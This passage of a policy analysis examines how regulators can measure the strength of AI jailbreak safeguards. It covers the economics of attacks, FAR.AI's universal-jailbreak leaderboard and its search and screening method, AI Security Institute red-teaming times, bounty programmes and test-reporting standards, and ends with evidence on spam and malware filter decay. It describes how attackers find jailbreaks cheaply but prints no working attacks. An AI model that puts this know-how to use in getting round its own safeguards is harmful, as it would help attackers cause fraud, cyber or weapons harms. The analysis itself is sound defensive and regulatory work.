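Since neither side moves last for good, an attack's value depends partly on how long it works. A profit-seeking attacker gains if

number of uses × (chance of success × gain per success − cost per use) > cost of finding the attack.

Suppose a gang spends $30,000 finding a jailbreak that makes a chatbot help with fraud. Each use costs $5 and has a 40% chance of bringing in $50, for an average profit of $15, so the gang breaks even after 2,000 uses. It loses $22,500 if the company blocks the jailbreak after 500 uses, and makes $120,000 if the jailbreak lasts for 10,000.

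The company can make this attack unprofitable by making jailbreaks harder to find or by blocking them sooner. Halving the number of times the gang can use a jailbreak has the same effect on whether it breaks even as doubling the cost of finding one. Testers can estimate that cost, but a regulator also needs to know how quickly the company blocks jailbreaks. A filter that costs $30,000 to break would deter this gang if the company notices misuse quickly, but not if it takes months.

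Sharing a jailbreak makes the problem worse. If 100 gangs split the $30,000, each pays $300 and breaks even after 20 uses. Together they still need 2,000 uses, but they could make them all in an afternoon, before the company notices. If someone posts the jailbreak online for free, later users pay nothing to find it, so every use with a positive expected return is worth making. A universal jailbreak has a similar advantage because the cost of one search is spread over many kinds of misuse.

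After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that uses mostly the same criteria. It scores how much more a jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort each attack takes and how easily attackers can get the technique. The total score puts the jailbreak in one of five bands, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

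A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do goes in the lowest band, whatever its other scores. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at the time would have been severe, but one that does so now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This rule makes sense for a single jailbreak, but "existing tools" includes other companies' models. If several companies have weak safeguards, each can argue that its own jailbreaks add nothing to what the others' models already allow.

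### What a law can demand

A law can't sensibly require zero successful attacks. A company could comply by blocking nearly everything or withdrawing its model, but it couldn't guarantee that result for a useful model. No test can cover every prompt, so a company can't show in advance that its safeguard will hold, although the proofs don't show that attackers will break every safeguard in practice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible for any provider. Anthropic has an interest in this being true, but it is probably right.

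The export controls on Fable 5 were a reaction to a single reported bypass. Anthropic says testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The classifier Anthropic trained to block the bypass also flags harmless coding requests more often. If governments respond this way to every bypass, companies will have a strong incentive to keep widening their filters, even when the bypasses aren't dangerous.

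Regulators can set requirements for the cost of an attack, detection and recovery that companies can meet and regulators can check. For example, a regulator could require that skilled testers with $100,000 and a month fail to find a universal jailbreak. It could also limit how many times a planted attack works before the company notices, and give the company three days to block that attack and obvious variations. These standards are meaningful because a company could fail them. The regulator could make them stricter for weapons than for scams.

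The main objection to cost thresholds is that they assume attackers want money. A terrorist group may value the harm itself, and a state may be willing to spend millions on an operation that earns nothing. Raising the price of a jailbreak from $30,000 to $60,000 won't deter either.

But these attackers have budgets too. A group with $20,000 can't buy a jailbreak that costs $200,000, and Vassilev's stated aim is to make the cost exceed attackers' resources, not just their profits. States can afford far more, but they may need the model less. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's models, argues that a model with strong hacking abilities helps an amateur much more than it helps a state that already employs hundreds of experts. That is plausible for hacking, but it is an opinion, not a measurement, and a state could still gain from doing the same work faster.

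This reply is weaker for catastrophic harms. A terrorist group doesn't need to pay for a search if a hobbyist has already posted a working jailbreak, and even when the average cost is high, someone may find one early by luck. If 20 groups each have a 2% chance of finding a jailbreak within their budgets, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33%. A regulator might accept those odds for scam letters, but not for biological weapons.

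Detection therefore matters more when the stakes are this high. Finding a jailbreak often takes many failed attempts, and a company that watches for them can suspend the account before an attempt succeeds, though a careful attacker may spread the attempts over several accounts. Recovery helps much less, because a company can fix its filter within hours but can't take back instructions that someone has already copied.

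## Attack tests on AI safeguards

A rule may require a safeguard to survive skilled testers with $100,000 and a month, but the rule's usefulness depends on how they test. Some testers run a fixed list of attacks chosen without regard to the safeguard, while others study the safeguard and revise their attacks as they go. A model can pass a fixed test and still fail an adaptive one within hours, so a regulator who sees a good result needs to know which kind of test produced it.

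### A perfect score on a fixed test

Fixed tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and developers still use them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has a section on "static jailbreak evaluations". *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, describes a fixed test of 39 text models. The testers scored each model's safety under normal conditions, applied a standard set of jailbreaks and scored it again with the same grader. The average score fell by almost 20 percentage points, and 35 of the 39 models got a lower safety grade. The test compares models fairly because they all face the same attacks, but it is harder to say what a perfect score would mean.

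Suppose a company draws 300 attacks at random from a large collection, and its filter stops all of them. The true attack success rate is probably not zero, but if it were as high as 1%, all 300 attacks would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts when none succeed, gives the same answer.

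A 1% success rate could still allow a lot of harm on a large service. If a chatbot receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is an attack, as many as ten attacks could succeed every day. If all million were attacks, perhaps because someone had automated them, up to 10,000 could succeed. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million test attacks with no successes.

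The bigger problem is that the calculation only holds if real attackers choose their attacks as the tester did, at random from the same collection. If exactly one attack in a collection of 1,000 works, a tester who tries 300 of them has a 70% chance of missing it. The company would then correctly report an attack success rate below 1%, since the rate across the collection is 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the working attack will use it every time and may share it, and everyone who has it will succeed 100% of the time. A larger sample helps only a little, because attackers can also write attacks that aren't in the collection.

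### What FAR.AI tested

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a much larger fixed test that measures the price of jailbreaks. It compared four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The researchers wrote 360 "attacker goals", which are harmful requests that a model should refuse, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals state a harmful intention fairly openly. The other half are technical requests with hardly any legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. The researchers excluded requests like "How to get a gun to shoot a crowd at a public event" from the technical half, because an attacker can leave out the crowd and just ask how to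 get a gun. Two outside experts rated each technical goal. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where much of the knowledge also has industrial uses.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) assembled another 500.

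Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them in stages. They tried each combination on eight goals per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 other goals with the same cutoff, then ran those that passed on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals (54 out of 72) in any one of the five domains.

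| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's average spending on model use for each universal jailbreak it found. They imply totals of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

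Such an average can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a sensible attacker would spend before finding a jailbreak. This attacker tries each combination on eight goals, drops it if it works on fewer than half, runs about 100 attempts in all on each of the others, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The cost is roughly the price of an attempt multiplied by the number of combinations tried and the number of attempts on each. They raise the estimate when the successful combinations resemble one another.

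On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The cost also depends heavily on the attacker's method. If the attacker skips the quick check on eight goals, a cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $6,200 instead of $581, even though the safeguards are the same.

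All these prices exclude labour and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which the hypothetical attacker already has. They are much better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Attack test results are also easy to misreport. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI writes that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". But the technical report counts a jailbreak that works in any one domain, and it lists none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but by another estimate cyber was the most expensive to attack of the four domains in which Grok failed. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the models, but a regulator who read only the announcement would overestimate what a $58 attack can do.

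### A floor and not a certificate

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered attack in this family reliably gets dangerous help from the model. Companies can meet it with defences that their competitors already use and have described publicly.

Failing the standard is strong evidence against a safeguard, because it shows that someone with a few hundred dollars and publicly available materials can get past it. The company also can't argue that nobody knew how to prevent this. It would have difficulty defending the safeguard under a law that requires "reasonable" measures, such as the Digital Services Act.

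Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also relies on the rule of three. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations, so the share of all combinations that work is probably below 0.3%. But there are 100 million combinations, so the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks. The figure also depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. Under its formula, 2,000 failures would have roughly doubled it, though the safeguards would have been no stronger.

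The expert's results show that a random search can reveal little about a skilled attacker. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 77% and 46% of the expert's combinations. At the expert's rates, an attacker would need an average of 1.3 tries to break Grok and 2.2 to break Gemini. The expert achieved this mostly by reusing building blocks that had often worked before. The expert and the random search did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

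Even the expert did not adapt to the models. The 500 combinations were the same for every model, and the expert did not revise them after seeing how a model responded. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, because these were too expensive to run at this scale. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore tests the two strongest models with fixed attacks, the kind they resist best.

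The grading may also have missed some jailbreaks. Three AI graders judged whether each answer complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal and contained enough harmful detail. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. These rates measure grading errors, not how often a safeguard blocks legitimate users. In biology, the graders missed a third of successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology goals would score about 48, below the 54 it needed to count as universal.

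That could partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, since the graders did recognise the expert's ten combinations against the older Grok 4.3. The estimate of a third also comes from only 60 answers. Timm and colleagues accept that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the errors don't affect comparisons between models. That is probably right for a gap this wide, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on a count of zero.

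The leaderboard also can't show how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users, because all 360 goals are harmful. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic loosened its near-total block on biology questions. That block may explain part of the model's clean biology result, and the result describes a safeguard that has since changed.

A test like this can still be useful to regulators. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, or use it to decide which models and domains need closer testing. The second idea seems especially sensible because skilled testers are scarce. Repeating a fixed test can also reveal uneven progress, as the comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 shows. The ten biology jailbreaks no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the expert found about as many jailbreaks as before, or more.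 If a company announced only the biology improvement, its statement would be accurate but would omit the results from those four domains.

### Testers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero.

The AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards in this way before and after release. Its experts attack the safeguards until they find a universal jailbreak, and they record how long it takes. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that it had found one in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, whereas FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were correct.

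The time these experts need has risen a lot in some cases. The institute tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. It got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to get past the newer system's. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

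But progress is uneven. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute's jailbreak team said that the time needed to break the latest models ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours, depending on the company (Davies, 2025). He also described a model that took about 10 minutes to break on most harmful subjects but about five hours, 30 times as long, on biological misuse. If a company quotes a single number for how hard its model is to jailbreak, a regulator should therefore ask which subject the number refers to.

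More capable models do not automatically have stronger safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into building and testing defences. Regulators can therefore usually treat a weak safeguard on an advanced model as the result of how the company chose to use its resources.

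Time to jailbreak is, as Davies said, a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are, what they already know and whether they happen to try the right idea early. The same team might also break the same safeguard faster next year because it has learned from other systems, which would make the safeguard look as if it had weakened. Hours leave out computing costs, while FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out labour, so converting one measure into the other requires more information.

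Still, the institute's results from 2026 show why a regulator should want adaptive tests. The institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. FAR.AI had tried 1,500 fixed combinations on the same model and found no universal jailbreak. It again found none in GPT-5.6. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in that model in every round of testing before launch and expected further testing to turn up similar ones, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card.

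The two sets of results aren't fully comparable. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the institute's findings, so FAR.AI may have tested improved versions. FAR.AI also used single chat requests with a few scripted follow-ups, while the institute's cyber attacks included long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Even so, a clean result on the leaderboard isn't a sign that skilled people can't break a model.

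Companies now automate some of this work. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6* system card that it used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. It also promised to continue the search after release and to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks that people report. This is a serious effort, but the hours measure only how much OpenAI searched. A regulator would learn more from the number of jailbreaks found each week, and whether that number fell while the search kept trying new approaches.

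In its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the AI Security Institute also proposes a way to organise such evidence. It asks developers to first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers then describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these are good enough, and set out how they will reassess them. Finally, they explain why all this is sufficient, ideally in a document that outsiders can criticise.

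A company should define the attacker its safeguard is meant to stop before testing begins, so that the safeguard can fail the test. If the company waits for the results, it can usually find a description of the attacker that makes the safeguard look adequate. For example, if a filter keeps out amateurs for a month but an expert breaks it in a day, the company could claim afterwards that the filter was only meant to stop amateurs.

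### What a bounty can show

Some companies run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders only if they break the company's safeguards, so participants have no reason to hold back. These programmes also reach people the company would never have thought to hire. The AI Security Institute counts them as safeguards in their own right because they can alert a company to attacks that are spreading online.

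The hours that companies report from these programmes can understate the total effort behind each jailbreak. The 27-hour average and the single 100-hour success from Anthropic's programme, for example, describe only the people who succeeded. If 100 people each spend 20 hours on a safeguard and four of them break it, the programme has used 2,000 hours, or 500 for each jailbreak, even though no successful participant needed more than 20.

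Both numbers are useful. The 500 hours roughly indicate how hard the problem is for the whole group, including people who had no real chance. The fastest success is more relevant to a dangerous attacker, who will not be typical of the group. A company that publishes only one number can make the same safeguard look 25 times stronger or weaker.

When nobody wins a bounty, the reason can be its terms rather than the strength of the safeguard. Skilled people may ignore a small reward, or keep a jailbreak that is worth more than the prize. The company also decides which questions an attacker must get the model to answer and whether partial success counts. Anthropic's later classifiers withstood the paid programme, but outside experts broke them, so a regulator who had seen only the bounty result would have thought them unbroken.

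### When a failed attack means little

A press release saying that an attack failed may not show how long the testers tried. The AI Security Institute needed more than seven hours to break the newer system in its biological comparison. If its experts had stopped after six hours, they could have truthfully reported that they found no universal jailbreak.

The rule of three also applies to time, assuming for simplicity that testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour. Ten hours without success then show, with 95% confidence, only that the average search takes longer than about 3.3 hours. To support a claim that the average is more than 100 hours, testers would have to search for about 300 hours without success.

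In practice, the chance of breaking a safeguard varies from hour to hour. Testers usually spend the first few hours learning how the safeguard behaves, so they are less likely to break it then, and their early failures are even weaker evidence that it works than the formula implies. After a month, a team may run out of ideas, and another month of testing by the same people might add little. A fresh team would probably add more.

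Testers can also fail because they aren't very good. One check is to give them both the real safeguard and a version with a weakness the company already knows about, without telling them which is which. If they miss the known weakness, their failure against the real safeguard is poor evidence of its strength. FAR.AI's leaderboard contains a rough version of this check, because the same attacks that failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke two other advanced models hundreds of times. The failures therefore weren't due to attacks that never work.

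This check has limits because a planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one. It works best when the company has the new team test an older version of the safeguard, from before the company fixed a flaw that an earlier tester had found. The company then also learns how long the new team takes to find the flaw compared with the earlier tester.

### What a test report should state

The statement "External experts found no universal jailbreak" could describe an afternoon of testing by two students or a year of testing by a government laboratory. To tell which, a regulator needs at least the following information.

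| Item | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Attacker skill | How many people took part, and what similar safeguards they had broken before |
| Access | Whether they used ordinary accounts, and what the company showed them or switched off for them |
| Budget | Fees, prizes and computing costs |
| Time | Total hours, including those of testers who failed, and the time to each success |
| Stopping rule | What was going to end the test, and who decided this before it began |
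| False positive rate | The share of legitimate requests in the same subject that this version blocks |
| Version tested | The model, filters, settings and dates, with every later change |

The result of an attack test depends partly on the access testers are given. Companies may suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests. If testers are exempt from suspension, the safeguard looks weaker than it is in normal use. If they aren't exempt and the company gives each of them only one account, it can look stronger, because a real attacker can open a new account and continue. It is probably best to run the test both ways. Testers should also be able to attack each layer separately. If the filter on answers is blocking all the harmful output and the model's own training is preventing none, a single fault in the filter defeats the whole safeguard, and a test of the whole system won't reveal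 that weakness.

The stopping rule matters because a company can run several tests and publish the one it likes. If a company hires five competent teams to work independently, and each has an even chance of breaking the safeguard within a week, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them fails to break it. That team's report may be honest and still mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the other four. Companies should therefore have to register each test with the regulator before it starts and submit the result whatever it is. Medical regulators worry about selective reporting in drug trials for much the same reason.

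Even with registration, a company could quietly try out attacks first and register a test only once it expected to pass. This isn't really a problem as long as the testers choose their own attacks, because a company that finds and fixes weaknesses before the official test is doing what the law is meant to encourage.

The false positive rate has to be measured on the same version of the safeguard that the testers attacked. Otherwise a company could use a very strict filter for the attack test and a looser one to measure false positives. The legitimate requests in the sample should also resemble dangerous ones. A filter for biological weapons will almost never block a request for a pasta recipe, so a company could lower its false positive rate just by adding recipes. Questions from virology students and hospital laboratories would be a fairer test.

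Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish a full report, because it would help attackers. FAR.AI removed details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report, gave the affected companies the full version in advance and offers it to government bodies on request. Regulators could work the same way. The seven items in the table would be of almost no use to an attacker, so companies have little excuse for leaving them out of the public version.

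### Who pays the testers

The company has the most to gain from a favourable report. If it hires the testers, it can choose a lenient firm, limit their hours or decline to renew the contract after a bad result. Most testers probably care about their reputation and want to find flaws. But a testing firm that depends on three or four large clients has a reason to word its conclusions gently, and a regulator can't tell from the report whether it did.

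Bounties reduce this problem because participants earn nothing by failing, but they don't remove it, since the company still writes the rules. Independent researchers can work without the company's cooperation. FAR.AI tested the models through the same paid interfaces that other customers use, and found that Grok 4.5 was easy to break. But outsiders see only the finished product, so they can't test a version with some of its layers removed, look at the company's logs or check how quickly its staff notice an attack.

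Government testers can get closer access to a system without being paid by the company. The AI Security Institute had access to several systems before release and worked with developers to fix the problems it found. But it relies on good relations with those companies, and a company that disliked the results could offer less time or a worse version next time. Release dates also limit pre-launch testing. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and the institute could not verify the final configuration, so the best available evidence came from an outdated version.

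It would be better for companies to pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose the testers, set their hours and receive the report first. Companies would still pay for the tests, but they couldn't shop around for testers. The main obstacle is that few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for the large developers or hope to. A regulator could partly manage these conflicts of interest by rotating teams and disclosing their past contracts. It should also reserve money for a second team whenever the first finds nothing, because that result is the hardest to check and the one a company most wants to advertise.

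## Spam and malware filters: measuring decay over time

An attack test measures how well a safeguard works at the time of the test. Email filters show what tends to happen afterwards, because researchers can run an old filter on newer mail and count what it misses. Their dated collections of spam go back to 1998, so email filtering probably has the longest record of any safeguard against opponents who adapt.

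A learning filter starts with messages that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and counts how often each word appears in each group. If "refund" appears in 4% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by eight. A word that appears in 0.2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail divides those odds by ten. The filter combines these numbers and blocks the message if the result is above a threshold.

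When spammers misspell suspicious words or add innocent ones, the filter can update its counts from the messages that users report. Some filters also use rules that programmers write by hand. SpamAssassin, a free filter that combines both methods, has had a rule for misspellings of "Viagra". These rules change only when someone updates them, so old versions of SpamAssassin show what spam looked like when they were released.

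### Which tricks died out

In a 2006 study, the computer scientists Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked how common 495 spam techniques were over several years, using a SpamAssassin test to detect each one. Of these techniques, 236 (48%) nearly disappeared, 64 (13%) held steady, and the rest fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports these counts and repeats the study on 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007. It found that 51% of techniques had died out and 31% had survived. Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which may explain why the share of survivors differed.

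A technique can also die out for reasons unrelated to filters, such as spammers switching to new mailing software. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, gives better evidence that filters were partly responsible. They ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, and counted how many of each release's new rules an average message triggered. For every release except the last, which was too recent to judge, the number fell after the release date. The January 2007 release, the best of the six at recognising spam, caught more than 65% of spam from 2006 but less than 30% of spam from 2007.

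Spammers did not always abandon a technique once filters detected it. The share of spam with subject lines in all capitals fell from 13% to 1% after SpamAssassin began to check for them. But the share with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%, perhaps because a single rule usually adds only part of the score needed to block a message.

Some old techniques also seem to have come back. In 2010 the share of spam that the 2007 release recognised best was growing again, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed a gap in the newer release. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer went through a similar cycle. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together.

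### Mail in order of arrival

For *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam collected all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. They ran each filter on the messages in order of arrival and gave it the correct label after each one. SpamAssassin's handwritten rules, used alone, missed about 7.7% of spam at the start of the period and 11.4% at the end. The learning filters did not get worse, and several improved a lot.

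The rules came from a version that was current in February 2004, so its programmers could already have seen most of the kinds of spam in the test. Rules frozen in August 2003 would probably have declined faster.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, turned this method into a shared benchmark. Its first spam track tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages (Cormack, 2006, *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*). A year later, the organisers added a more realistic test with delayed feedback, since most people don't report spam the moment it arrives. A filter had to classify up to about 1,000 further messages before receiving the correct label for an earlier one.

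The delay made most filters worse. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) reports that the error of one of the best filters rose from 0.054% to 0.167% on the main English collection. This error is the chance that the filter rates a random spam message as less suspicious than a random legitimate one. Even so, the best filters had improved since 2005 and the new mail was no harder to sort, so Cormack concluded that spammers had not defeated filters that read a message's content.

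Filters make more errors when the gap between their training mail and the mail they sort is longer. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained the same filter on mail of different ages and tested each version on the same recent month. With one person's mail, the error was 0.02% when the training messages were from the month before and 0.2% when they were about six months old. The error did not rise steadily with age, since it was 0.1% for messages a month older still.

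They also tried training the filter on new spam but old legitimate mail, and to their surprise it did worse than a filter trained only on old messages. The filter had partly learned to tell new messages from old ones, using clues such as dates and the version numbers of mail servers. Because all its recent examples were spam, it was more likely to mistake recent legitimate mail for spam. An AI company could make the same mistake if it regularly added the latest jailbreaks to its classifier's training data but never updated the examples of harmless requests.

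### How mixed dates hide decay

Researchers often test a detector by shuffling all their samples, training it on most of them and testing it on the rest. This works well if the samples don't change over time, but if they do, the detector benefits from training on samples newer than some of those it is tested on. *Time-Sensitive Sampling for Spam Filtering* (2004) showed that this method makes spam filters look more accurate than they are, because the training set is more likely to include messages closely related to the test messages.

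Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a detector catches 98% of malware from families it saw in training but 38% of malware from new families. Its developer stops updating it at the end of December, and new families gradually replace the old ones.

| Month after the freeze | Malware from families seen in training | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 95% | 95% |
| February | 85% | 89% |
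| March | 75% | 83% |
| April | 65% | 77% |
| May | 55% | 71% |
| June | 45% | 65% |

The average detection rate over the six months is 80%. If the developer instead shuffles the samples from all six months and trains on nine-tenths of them, nearly every malware family will appear in the training data and the measured rate will be almost 98%. Someone who read only that result would expect the detector to miss about one malicious program in 50, but in June it misses more than one in three.

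The average can also mislead, since 80% is too low for January and much too high for June. A regulator should ask for the monthly figures and the date of the newest training sample. Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, has run malware tests of this kind, freezing each product and then trying it on samples that appeared later.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They rated each detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps that the detector flags with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. A perfect score is 1.

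| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the training and test data are both 90% malware, and the decay seems to vanish even though the dates are in the right order. The scores are high mainly because almost all the test apps are malicious. A detector that flagged every app would get an F1 of about 0.95 on that test, but only 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malicious. MaMaDroid's original paper reported a score of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

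Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose three conditions for a fair test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The harmless and malicious samples must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to recognise an app's age, much as the spam filter did. And the proportion of malicious samples in the test must be close to that in the real world.

These conditions can also change which product looks best. A buyer comparing the best scores in the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, but it came last in the realistic test. A third detector, based on deep learning, had the highest average score over two years. DREBIN beat it for the first few months, so the right choice depended partly on how often the buyer could retrain the detector.

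Retraining helps, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even continually retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. A company that retrains its filter every month still has to test each new version.

### What "99.9% blocked" leaves out

Google has long said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Several commercial filters do as well or better in VBSpam, a test that Virus Bulletin repeats every quarter. The test sends live mail to all the products at the same time, so none can train on the messages in advance.

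The *VBSpam email security comparative review* published in June 2026 (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested products on 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate ones and 53 newsletters, received over 16 days in May. A product's score is the percentage of spam it catches minus five times its false positive rate, with newsletters counting for less than other legitimate mail. The basic award requires a score of at least 98 and reasonably fast mail delivery. The top award requires a catch rate of at least 99.5% and no false positives apart from an occasional newsletter.

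The penalty for blocking legitimate mail can decide whether a product passes. *VBSpam email security comparative review December 2025* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025) reports that Coro Email Security caught 99.758% of spam in the last round of 2025 but scored only 97.884 because it blocked 0.38% of legitimate mail. In June 2026 it blocked none and won the top award.

| Product, June 2026 | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked | Final score |
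|---|---|---|---|
| Net at Work NoSpamProxy | 99.988% | 0% | 99.988 |
| Coro Email Security | 99.925% | 0% | 99.925 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 0% | 99.217 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 0.17% | 92.118 |
| Rspamd (free version) | 68.013% | 3.31% | 51.594 |

NoSpamProxy and Zoho Mail both caught more than 99% of spam, but NoSpamProxy missed 12 messages and Zoho missed about 600. When success rates are this close to 100%, a regulator can compare products more easily by counting the messages they miss.

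A filter can also block a high percentage of all spam while performing poorly against the most dangerous messages. Suppose a company receives 99,000 crude advertisements and 1,000 phishing messages, which are meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. A filter that stops all the advertisements and 900 of the phishing messages has blocked 99.9% of the total but let through a tenth of the phishing. Virus Bulletin avoids this problem by reporting phishing separately, and most products in the June test still caught over 99.8% of it.

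The result also depends on where the spam comes from. About four-fifths of the June spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects it through decoy addresses. Decoys attract bulk mail, but a criminal targeting one company's accounts department will write to its actual staff. The test is therefore probably weak evidence of how well filters stop carefully targeted attacks.

A measured false positive rate of zero is uncertain here because the sample of legitimate mail was small. By the rule of three, a product that blocked none of 1,177 legitimate messages could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.25%. At that rate, an office that receives 2,000 legitimate messages a day would lose about five of them.

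Vendors also had some control over what the public saw. *Virus Bulletin VBSpam Q2 2026* (2026), a record from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), shows that Virus Bulletin announced the test on 1 April, a month before it began. Vendors couldn't see the messages early, but they had time to check that their products were working well. About half of the products took part privately, and their results remain unpublished, so the public results may overstate how well the industry as a whole performs.

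Microsoft uses a different measure, the number of serious threats missed per 1,000 users. Microsoft (2026) reports that its own product, Defender, missed fewer than any other it evaluated between February and April 2026. Easy spam doesn't inflate this measure as it does the percentage. But Microsoft ran the comparison itself, and any such count omits threats that nobody recognised. Microsoft also calls removing messages after delivery an increasingly critical backstop. Removal helps, but someone may already have clicked on the link, so a regulator should ask whether "blocked" means that the message never reached the inbox.

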